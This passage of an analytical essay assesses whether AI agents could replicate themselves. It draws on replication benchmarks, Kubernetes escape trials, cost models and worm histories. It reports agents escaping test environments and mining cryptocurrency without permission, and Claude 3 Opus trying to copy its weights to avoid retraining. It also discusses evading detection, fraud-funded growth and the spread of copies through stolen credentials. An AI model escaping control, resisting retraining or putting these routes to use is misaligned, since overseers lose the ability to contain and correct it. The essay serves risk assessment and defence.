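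- obtaining money or computing power
- installing and running the model on new machines
- keeping access to those machines for a long time

The 86 tasks fell into 20 families and used simulated versions of outside services where possible. In one family, a model had to sign up for a cloud account (an account for renting computers over the internet), with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it had to pass a simple identity check of the kind banks use, known as "know your customer" (KYC).

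Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 in their hardest versions. Models could rent machines from cloud companies, handle cryptocurrency payments and copy weights out of lightly protected systems. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic protections around weights and to set up agents that would keep running.

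These scores measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 6.7 per cent of single attempts scores 50 per cent. If replication took four independent steps and an agent scored 50 per cent on each, it would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time with ten attempts at each step, and about once in 50,000 tries with one attempt at each. Many of the real scores were well above 50 per cent, but the example shows how much the chance of success depends on whether an agent can try again. An agent can usually repeat a failed command, but if it fails an identity check, the company may block the application.

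AISI's *RepliBench* announcement argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, at least "under the model we are considering". It does not claim that a model that passes every task can complete a whole replication. The researchers prepare the starting state for each task. In a real replication, the agent would start each step with whatever the previous step produced, such as an account with a low spending limit or a misconfigured server.

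Failure at one step is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model can't replicate, because another route may avoid that step. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm never had to pass an identity check, since they took over machines instead of renting them. A model that fails the check can't open certain accounts by itself, but it may still be able to replicate. Black and colleagues wrote that the ability might soon emerge with improvements in the weak areas "or with human assistance". If a person opened one account for an agent, every copy able to share that account would avoid the identity check.

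Later copies don't have to start over in all four domains. Getting a closed model's weights out of its developer's systems may be the hardest step, but it has to succeed only once, because each copy then has the weights on its own machine and can read them. Later generations therefore have an easier task than the original did, which favours the identical-copy argument. However, every new copy uses more money and machines.

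One RepliBench task family, Recursive Replication, tested whether a model could set up copies across a network of machines and whether a copy could then do the same. It belonged to the domain of running on new machines, one of the two domains in which models did worst.

Scores have since risen from 5 to 60 per cent, a rise that Air and colleagues cite and that covers 11 of the 20 families, according to AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report. The leading models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

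Those figures are more than a year old, and the installation step has improved quickly, as the gap between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 in Palisade's tests shows. The steps that were weak in 2025 therefore can't be expected to hold back the models of late 2026. But better models may still face the same limits on money and accounts, because somebody else decides whether to pay the agent or give it access.

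### When the platform supplies the access

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a copy lacked very little. Their agents worked inside Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines (a cluster). When an operator requests more instances of a program, Kubernetes finds room for them, starts each from the same template and runs them under the same account. A new instance therefore has the same permissions as the old ones, including any permission to start more. The repaired identical-copy argument applies very well until the cluster is full.

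Zhang and colleagues tested agents with downloadable models and agents whose models ran on their developers' servers. Each new instance of the first kind needed a full set of weights, and the researchers gave it four data-centre graphics processors. Agents of the second kind copied only the agent software and its settings, and kept sending requests to the same provider. Their copies started quickly and needed no graphics processor, but all depended on that provider.

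In a second scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down instances in the agent's deployment, the group of instances that Kubernetes manages as a unit. The agent's instructions were to keep its service available. Starting more instances in the same deployment was no use, because the process would shut those down as well. To escape, the agent had to create a separate deployment. The researchers ran ten trials with each model:

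| Model | Trials in which it started a new instance | Trials in which it escaped to a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8 | 0 |

Most of these agents could make copies but often put them where the same process would remove them. A test that counted only new instances would rank o4-mini above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although none of o4-mini's copies had a lasting place to run. Some other failures were simple mistakes about the environment: GPT-4o tried to scale up a deployment that didn't exist, and Qwen3-8B scaled up one that belonged to a different service.

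Even after a successful escape, the new deployment was still on the same cluster, where the cluster's owner could delete it. It might also have fewer permissions than the old one, because Kubernetes runs a new deployment under a default account unless its template names another. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the escaped copies could make further copies.

How far these results apply elsewhere depends on who gives agents this much control. Zhang and colleagues accept that large companies restrict what programs on a cluster may do, but argue that individual developers and small teams often give an agent direct control. They mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding instances on a user's cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which uses the same two scenarios, warns about agents that disregard resource quotas or instructions not to multiply. An agent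 can ignore an instruction, but a platform that enforces a quota of ten instances will not start an eleventh unless the agent also has permission to raise the quota.

### Agents that rent their model

This dependence is greatest in agents such as OpenClaw, which rent their model from a provider. The text files that make one of these agents distinct total about 50 kilobytes. On a slow connection of 10 megabits a second, they take 0.04 seconds to send, while the 119 gigabytes of Palisade's largest Qwen model would take more than 26 hours. A new agent made from these files is a copy only in the looser sense used for the Toronto worm.

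The copying is so easy that a success provides almost no evidence about how far the agent could spread. Each new copy needs a server, which can be very cheap or even free, and access to a model. If it uses its parent's account, the two share one bill and one limit on requests per minute. If that limit allows enough requests for five busy agents, fifty copies sharing the account can do no more work than five.

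The provider therefore has a lot of power over these agents. It can close an agent's account, or look for the pattern of requests that such agents produce and block it across many accounts. An agent whose files are plain text can switch to another provider, though it will do worse if the new model is weaker. But as long as only a few companies offer models that can work independently for long periods, those companies could stop most of these agents.

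A 2026 experiment examined how well an agent's character survives a change of model. A persona (a consistent character that a model adopts) running on a specially trained version of GPT-4o specified how to train an ordinary GPT-4o to take over its role, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original was then shown pairs of answers, one its own and one from the newly trained model, and picked its own 29 times in 50, little better than guessing. The test is a poor measure of fidelity, because the original picked its own answer only 11 times in 50 when the other came from an ordinary GPT-4o that had been given the persona's instructions but no extra training.

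To move, the persona needed access to a training service and to a second company's model, and the researchers provided both. An offspring would need the same access again to repeat the process.

### Money spent once and money earned

When access must be paid for, every further generation of copies needs money. If a copy costs $1.50 an hour to run, or $36 a day, and the first system starts with $720, it can pay for one copy for 20 days or twenty copies for one day. Giving every copy access to the wallet doesn't increase that total of 20 copy-days.

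Replicating quickly only uses up the money sooner. If the population doubles every day, from one to two to four to eight, it uses 15 copy-days in the first four days. The 16 copies running on the fifth day use up the remaining five copy-days in seven and a half hours. An observer on the fourth day would have seen exponential growth. Starting with twice as much money would delay the end by only about a day.

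Income changes this, if each copy earns more than it costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. They count the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Only what a copy earns beyond that can pay for another. If removal ends its life after a certain number of days, its reproduction number is roughly

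R = (daily income − daily cost) × days of life ÷ cost of making one copy

Suppose that making a copy costs $200, including failed attempts, and that a copy lasts ten days. At a running cost of $36 a day, the results are:

| Daily income per copy | Daily surplus | R |
|---|---|---|
| $36 | $0 | 0 |
| $40 | $4 | 0.2 |
| $50 | $14 | 0.7 |
| $56 | $20 | 1.0 |
| $72 | $36 | 1.8 |

A copy that earns $50 a day and costs $36 a day to run makes a profit of $14, but its line will still die out because R is 0.7. If the running cost fell by a third, to $24 a day, the profit would nearly double to $26, and R would rise to 1.3.

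Income per copy is also likely to fall as the population grows, because identical agents tend to offer the same services to the same customers. If those customers spend $720 a day in total and each copy costs $36 a day to run, their spending can support 20 copies, and a twenty-first would push average income below cost. Growth would stop before then, because the copies also have to pay for replacements. To grow further, they would have to find new kinds of work, which again requires the ability to adapt.

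There is little real-world evidence of what agents earn. Qu and colleagues mention a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1.50 an hour, running an agent for that week would cost $252, more than it earned. At $1 an hour, the figure MiniMax has reported for one of its models, the cost would be $168 and the profit $32. Saving $200 for a copy would then take more than six weeks. A second agent publishing another 2,000 posts might not earn another $200.

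Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of complete freelance projects on which a leading agent of 2025 succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. They are also getting more tools for handling money. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let an agent transfer assets or place trades, while earlier ones mostly let it read data.

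Who holds the money affects how easily someone could stop the copies. Qu and colleagues describe copies with independent wallets, copies that share one wallet, and copies that keep a private wallet but pass part of their surplus to the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer can halt replication by withdrawing the funds. Independent wallets remove that control, but a copy that earns too little then fails because it gets no help from more successful copies. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, early populations will probably have an owner with a financial interest in them, and investigators could try to trace that owner through the payments.

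In November 2024, METR estimated how large a population of AI agents could become if the agents earned money through crime. It calculated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain payments. METR expected the agents to have some trouble buying specialised processors, since they are not legal persons, but estimated that gaming processors sold to the public made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI models. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

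At $36 a day, a copy costs $13,140 a year, so every $100 million of annual income would support about 7,600 copies, many more than in any experiment so far. METR assumed the 5 per cent share to explore its consequences and did not derive it from a test of what agents can earn. The estimate indicates how many copies a criminal market could support, but whether a few copies could grow to that number depends on how much each one earns while the population is small and how quickly banks and the police respond.

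The fictional scenario *ai 2027 rogue replication timeline* describes growth of this kind. People release AIs with start-up money and instructions to generate income. The AIs spend most of that income on more computing power, and their number rises exponentially within months. This requires their income to stay well above their costs while thousands of them compete for the same victims and customers.

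### Open weights and captured machines

Open-weight models give defenders of the identical-copy argument a good reply to much of this. A copy that runs on such a model needs no account with a provider, so nobody can revoke its right to use the model. Open models also trail closed ones by less than they used to. AISI reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Closing an agent's account with a leading provider may therefore set the agent back by only several months of progress.

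A copy that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't need a model account, but a model as large as GLM-5.2 needs a very expensive server. The copy could instead pay a company that hosts open models, but then it would have an account that someone could close. The advantage over a closed model is that many companies may host an open one, so losing access to one host need not stop the copy.

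An agent that captures machines avoids the bills, because the machines' owners pay for the hardware and electricity. Running a copy then costs the agent almost nothing, and the limit of 20 copy-days disappears. Captured machines may also hold passwords and keys that open others. In that case, credentials don't run out as the population grows, since each new copy may find more. The agent still lacks closure in the engineers' sense, but its surroundings continue to supply what it needs.

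Stolen credentials can sustain the spread only if each captured machine leads, on average, to more than one other. Suppose one captured machine in four holds usable credentials, and these open three more machines suitable for a copy. Each copy then gains access to 0.75 new machines on average, and a population that relied on this route alone would die out. If half the machines hold such credentials, the average is 1.5 and the population can grow. The average would fall again as copies on the same network found passwords to machines they had already taken, or as owners noticed the intrusion and changed the passwords.

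The experiments with captured machines don't give a realistic value for this average, because the researchers placed the credentials there themselves. To estimate it, researchers would have to survey ordinary company networks and count how many suitable machines an intruder could typically reach with the credentials stored there.

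## Computer worms and AI incidents outside the laboratory

Computer worms provide a natural test of the identical-copy argument, because every copy of a worm runs the same short program, and that program has already copied itself. In each of the four worms that researchers measured especially closely, identical copies spread very far, and their reproduction number then fell, mainly because they ran short of targets or network capacity, or because people repaired the machines. Every copy of Code Red was also programmed to stop spreading on a set date. The operators of Mirai and Conficker rewrote their worms along the way, but the changes helped the worms spread.

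| Worm | Largest count | What ended its growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, second version (July 2001) | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours | few vulnerable computers left, then a stopping date in the worm's code | 275,000 infections when it restarted in August |
| Slammer (January 2003) | at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes | congested networks, then few vulnerable computers left | infected computers whose traffic network managers had blocked |
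| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 devices | repairs by network operators | about 100,000 devices three months after the peak |
| Conficker (2008) | 6.5 million computers by one count, 15 million by another | few vulnerable computers left | nearly a million computers after six years |

### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web-server software through a weakness that the company had patched 16 days before the worm appeared on 12 July 2001. Each copy used a random-number generator to produce a list of internet addresses, then tried them in order. Such a generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same list. The author had written a fixed seed into the first version, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. (Each copy actually worked through a hundred lists at once, but all copies had the same hundred.)

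In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured the worm by monitoring a block of about 16.8 million addresses that contained no vulnerable computers. Computers infected with the first version all tried the same 23 addresses in that block. The researchers rebuilt the worm's address generator and found that it produced exactly those 23. The first three computers to probe the block were not on any of the worm's lists, so no copy could have found them. The researchers believe that whoever released the worm infected those three directly.

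The shared list made most copies useless. A new copy started at the top, where it found only computers that already had the worm or could resist it. If all copies worked at the same speed, the first would always be furthest down the list and would make every new infection, leaving the others with a reproduction number of zero. Ten thousand copies would then spread no faster than one. Real computers differ in speed, so some copies could overtake others, but the worm's first version still spread slowly and did little damage.

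On 19 July a second version appeared. It differed from the first only in that its seed varied from copy to copy, so the copies no longer all tried the same addresses. They were no better at breaking into a computer, but the new version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute.

An AI agent's choices are partly random, so its copies would not follow one another as closely as Code Red's did. But if they inherited the same notes and instructions, they could all favour the same targets and waste a lot of effort. The Toronto worm's copies avoided this by reserving targets.

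The second version's growth was exponential for only about five and a half hours. It guessed at random among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a guess would find one of the 359,000 computers about once in 12,000 tries. After copies had infected nine-tenths of them, finding an uninfected one would take about 120,000 tries. The spread was already slowing when, at midnight, a date check in the code made every copy stop looking for new computers to infect.

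The same code made the worm start again at the beginning of the next month. On 1 August it infected about 275,000 computers, fewer than in the first outbreak, and Moore and colleagues attribute most of the difference to patching. They checked a random sample of the original victims every day. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32 per cent had the patch before the worm returned. The share then rose to 64 per cent. Patching, and therefore the worm's prospects, varied greatly between countries. By 14 August about 66 per cent of the infected computers in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 13 per cent in China.

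Restarting a computer removed Code Red, which existed only in working memory, but the computer could be reinfected because the weakness was still there. On 19 July so many copies were searching for vulnerable computers that they reinfected many machines while the owners were installing the patch.

An unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began using the same weakness on 4 August. According to CAIDA, the internet-measurement group that tracked both worms, CodeRedII sent one probe in eight to a random address and the rest to addresses similar to its own, where computers were more likely to run the same software. A copy in a large organisation with many unpatched servers therefore had far more opportunities to spread than an identical copy on a well-maintained network.

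### Slammer

Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so Palisade's largest Qwen model is more than 300 million times its size. It attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, about six months after the weakness it used was discovered, and each copy could infect a computer by sending it a single packet of data. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected computers in the first half-hour and say the true number was undoubtedly higher.

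The Slammer worm's growth slowed before it ran out of targets, because its copies were competing for network capacity. Early on, an average copy sent about 4,000 probes a second. After three minutes, the copies together peaked at about 55 million probes a second. With 75,000 copies, that was about 730 each, less than a fifth of the early rate. Once a network was full, another copy on it mostly took capacity from the copies already there.

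Slammer also shows why differences between copies can matter. Its author made mistakes in the random-number generator, so each copy cycled through only some of the internet's addresses. But the copies started from different seeds, and together they covered almost all of the addresses. Moore and colleagues note that without this variety, the worm could not have reached large parts of the internet, however many computers it infected.

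Within an hour, many network managers had started blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable computer. The researchers followed the response for twelve hours but did not measure how long the copies survived.

### Mirai

Mirai infected routers, cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, estimated its size by counting the devices searching for others to infect at the start of each hour. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, in August 2016, and the number of infected devices settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 in September.

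Copies of Mirai did not last long. Restarting a device removed the worm, as with Code Red, and rival malware could remove it too. Each copy of Mirai shut down competing programs on its device, including other versions of Mirai. Other versions became common after someone published the source code at the end of September. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers, and by mid-October two newer groups had overtaken the original. A rival can lower a worm's reproduction number by occupying devices the worm could have infected and by removing copies before they spread.

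In late November a new version used a weakness in home routers, and the number of infected devices rose to 600,000. It soon fell again, probably because Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, patched its customers' routers. By the end of February 2017 about 100,000 infected devices remained. Much of the fall since September occurred in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia alone lost about 38,600 infected devices, or 98.5 per cent of its total, which suggests that some network operators had taken action.

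The Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* says that internet providers cleaned up 92 per cent of the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) in 14 days by isolating infected networks. The whole botnet took months to shrink by two-thirds, so the figure cannot be true of all of it, but it may be true of particular providers. If it is, a copy's lifetime can depend heavily on who supplies the internet connection.

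Mirai could not fully replicate on its own either. An infected device searched for other vulnerable devices and reported them to a server, and a separate program run by the operators then installed the worm on them. A copy cut off from that program could not have made another copy, even if its own code was intact.

Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices, which recorded 300 million attempted infections, to study the later contest between Mirai and its variants. It found that the botnets would have died out if their operators had not kept starting new infections. A worm can therefore have hundreds of thousands of copies and a reproduction number (R) below 1. If R is 0.9, each device that the operators infect leads to ten infections on average, including the first, so infecting a thousand devices a day would produce about ten thousand infections.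 The botnet would look as if it were spreading by itself, but it would shrink as soon as the operators stopped.

Some botnets outlast their operators. Mozi was also made up of household devices, but they communicated directly with one another. In late 2023 someone sent out an update meant to dismantle it, and observers widely described this as a complete takedown. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen report in *MoZombie* that more than two years later it was still spreading without anyone maintaining it.

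### Conficker

Conficker is the best evidence among these worms that copying can continue without human help. It appeared in November 2008 and attacked Windows computers through a weakness that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of all computers still lacked the patch. In early 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, took over the internet addresses where the worm got its instructions. Apart from two lapses that March, this cut the operators off from their botnet. But the worm did not need instructions to copy itself, and it kept growing until about the end of 2010.

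Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked Conficker in 62 countries using records of computers that tried to contact those addresses. They found that no patch or arrest explained when the decline began, and concluded that the worm had run out of vulnerable computers. Infections mostly peaked first in the countries where it had grown fastest, as one would expect if it had used up its targets sooner there.

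In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by only 37 per cent a year, halving about every 18 months. National centres that helped people clean their computers made no measurable difference. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have ignored the infections because the worm had lost its operators and seemed harmless. The Conficker Working Group (2010) called its inability to clean up infected computers its biggest failure.

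Estimates of Conficker's size vary widely. Dark Reading (2012) gives about 6.5 million infected computers when the group neutralised the botnet, and 1.7 million at the end of 2011. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) mentions estimates of 15 million at the peak. If the median rate of decline applied worldwide, the nearly one million infections left in 2014 would imply a peak of five to six million. That is closer to 6.5 million than to 15 million, but the check is rough because the sources counted differently.

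Infected computers are hard to count because one computer can appear under several internet addresses. During two weeks of August 2001, researchers tracking the Code Red worm saw two million addresses spreading it, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Anyone estimating a population of AI agents from their network traffic could overcount them for the same reason.

Conficker kept infecting new computers during its long decline, mainly by using weak or stolen passwords. Its reproduction number was below 1, but a population of millions of copies can last for years even as it shrinks.

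### Detection after the first copy

Critics of the Palisade study argue that an AI agent would be much easier to notice than a worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. Futurism reports that he thinks the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

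Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine in AI work, vary in form and take an hour at most, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Some of their agents found that the model was publicly available and downloaded it to the new machine, as an ordinary developer would, instead of sending the weights from the parent. The researchers had not suggested this.

Which side is right probably depends on the network. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour averages about 264 megabits a second, more than a quarter of a one-gigabit connection. This would be hard to miss in a small office, but might look normal in a data centre that trains or serves models. A model of that size needs powerful graphics processors, so the machines that could run a copy are often on networks where large transfers are common. But a server that regularly downloads models may never have sent one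 to a stranger's machine, and a company could set an alarm for such a transfer. Palisade used targets with no monitoring, so it did not test whether a defender would have noticed.

The ten-day median is also a poor guide to how long a population of copies would remain hidden. It covers intrusions of every kind, including many that involve far less data. Defenders also have more chances to find a copy as the number of copies grows. Suppose each copy faces a constant risk of discovery, with an even chance of being found within ten days. If 20 copies are running and the risks are independent, defenders have an even chance of finding at least one within 12 hours. With 100 copies, that period falls to less than two and a half hours.

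The record of worms suggests that finding a copy is often easier than stopping the rest. Two researchers received logs of Code Red's attacks on 13 July 2001 and worked through the night to disassemble the program. Six days later, the second version infected 359,000 computers through the same weakness. For years, defenders against Conficker could identify infected computers but could not get most of them cleaned.

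AI agents would at least give defenders more time than Slammer did. Many networks had filters in place within an hour, but Slammer had finished spreading by then. At 30 to 60 minutes per replication, an AI agent would have produced one or two generations in that hour. But filters against an AI agent would probably have to be more disruptive. In their Slammer paper, Moore and colleagues call the worm an ideal case for filtering, because its packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little essential traffic. If Slammer had used a channel that ordinary websites needed, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Defenders would face that problem with an AI agent that moves its weights by the same methods as ordinary file transfers.

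### When closing one weakness is not enough

A conventional worm can use only the weaknesses its author programmed it to use. If everyone fixes them, its reproduction number falls to zero. It can then spread further only if someone gives it a new method. Mirai's operators added one in November 2016, and Conficker's operators added others a month after the worm's release.

An AI agent might find another weakness without such help. In Palisade's four-machine chain, each copy faced a different weakness that the prompt did not describe, and the Toronto worm exploited many kinds of weakness. If an agent can use any of five weaknesses, each present on one machine in ten independently of the others, about 41 per cent of machines will have at least one. If defenders fix one of the five everywhere, that share falls to 34 per cent and the agent's reproduction number falls by about a sixth, whereas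 a worm that relied on that weakness alone would stop spreading.

Palisade did not test this directly, because each target had one easy weakness and nobody fixed it during a run. An agent that can use four easy weaknesses may still fail on a machine where only a difficult one remains. A company could also stop the agent without knowing which weakness it used, for example by preventing its graphics servers from connecting to unfamiliar machines.

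### AI agents that left their intended environment

In a few known incidents, AI agents have gone beyond their intended environments. In the best-known case, a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped from the restricted environment where the company was testing it in early 2026, gained access to the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. According to Air and colleagues, the incident involved no transfer of weights or replication, so there was no copy that could have made another.

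Escaping a test environment does not give a model access to its own weights or to hardware that can run them. Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power. If he is right, an agent like Mythos would have to obtain unusually powerful machines for each generation of copies, however skilled it was at escaping.

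In a December 2025 study, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Live Science mentions no copying in its brief account. Mining could in principle help an agent pay for more machines, but this case is not evidence that an agent has replicated outside a laboratory.

The misconfigured agent that Zhang and colleagues mention came closer to replication, because it kept adding instances on a user's cluster. As they describe it, one agent was adding the instances, which would be repeated copying by a single system rather than copies making further copies.

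Some models have also tried to move their own weights during controlled tests. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5 per cent in the comparison condition. These results are evidence of what a model may attempt under particular conditions, but they do not show that it can replicate, because moving the weights is only one of the steps.

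None of these accounts describes a copy that made another working copy outside an experiment. In May 2026 O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a locally running language model to spread copies in the wild. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a small population of copies could escape notice, especially on rented machines that nobody monitors closely.

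If investigators found many copies of an AI agent in the wild, they would still have to work out where each one came from. A person could have started each one separately, or could be replacing copies as they disappeared, as Mirai's operators did. To confirm a second generation, investigators would need records showing that one copy had set up another without human help. Researchers tracking Code Red could distinguish the first three infections from later ones because they knew which addresses the worm would try. An AI agent has no fixed list of addresses, so investigators would have to rely on login records, file transfers and the agent's own logs. The Toronto researchers found they could not trust their worm's logs once it had begun rewriting its code.
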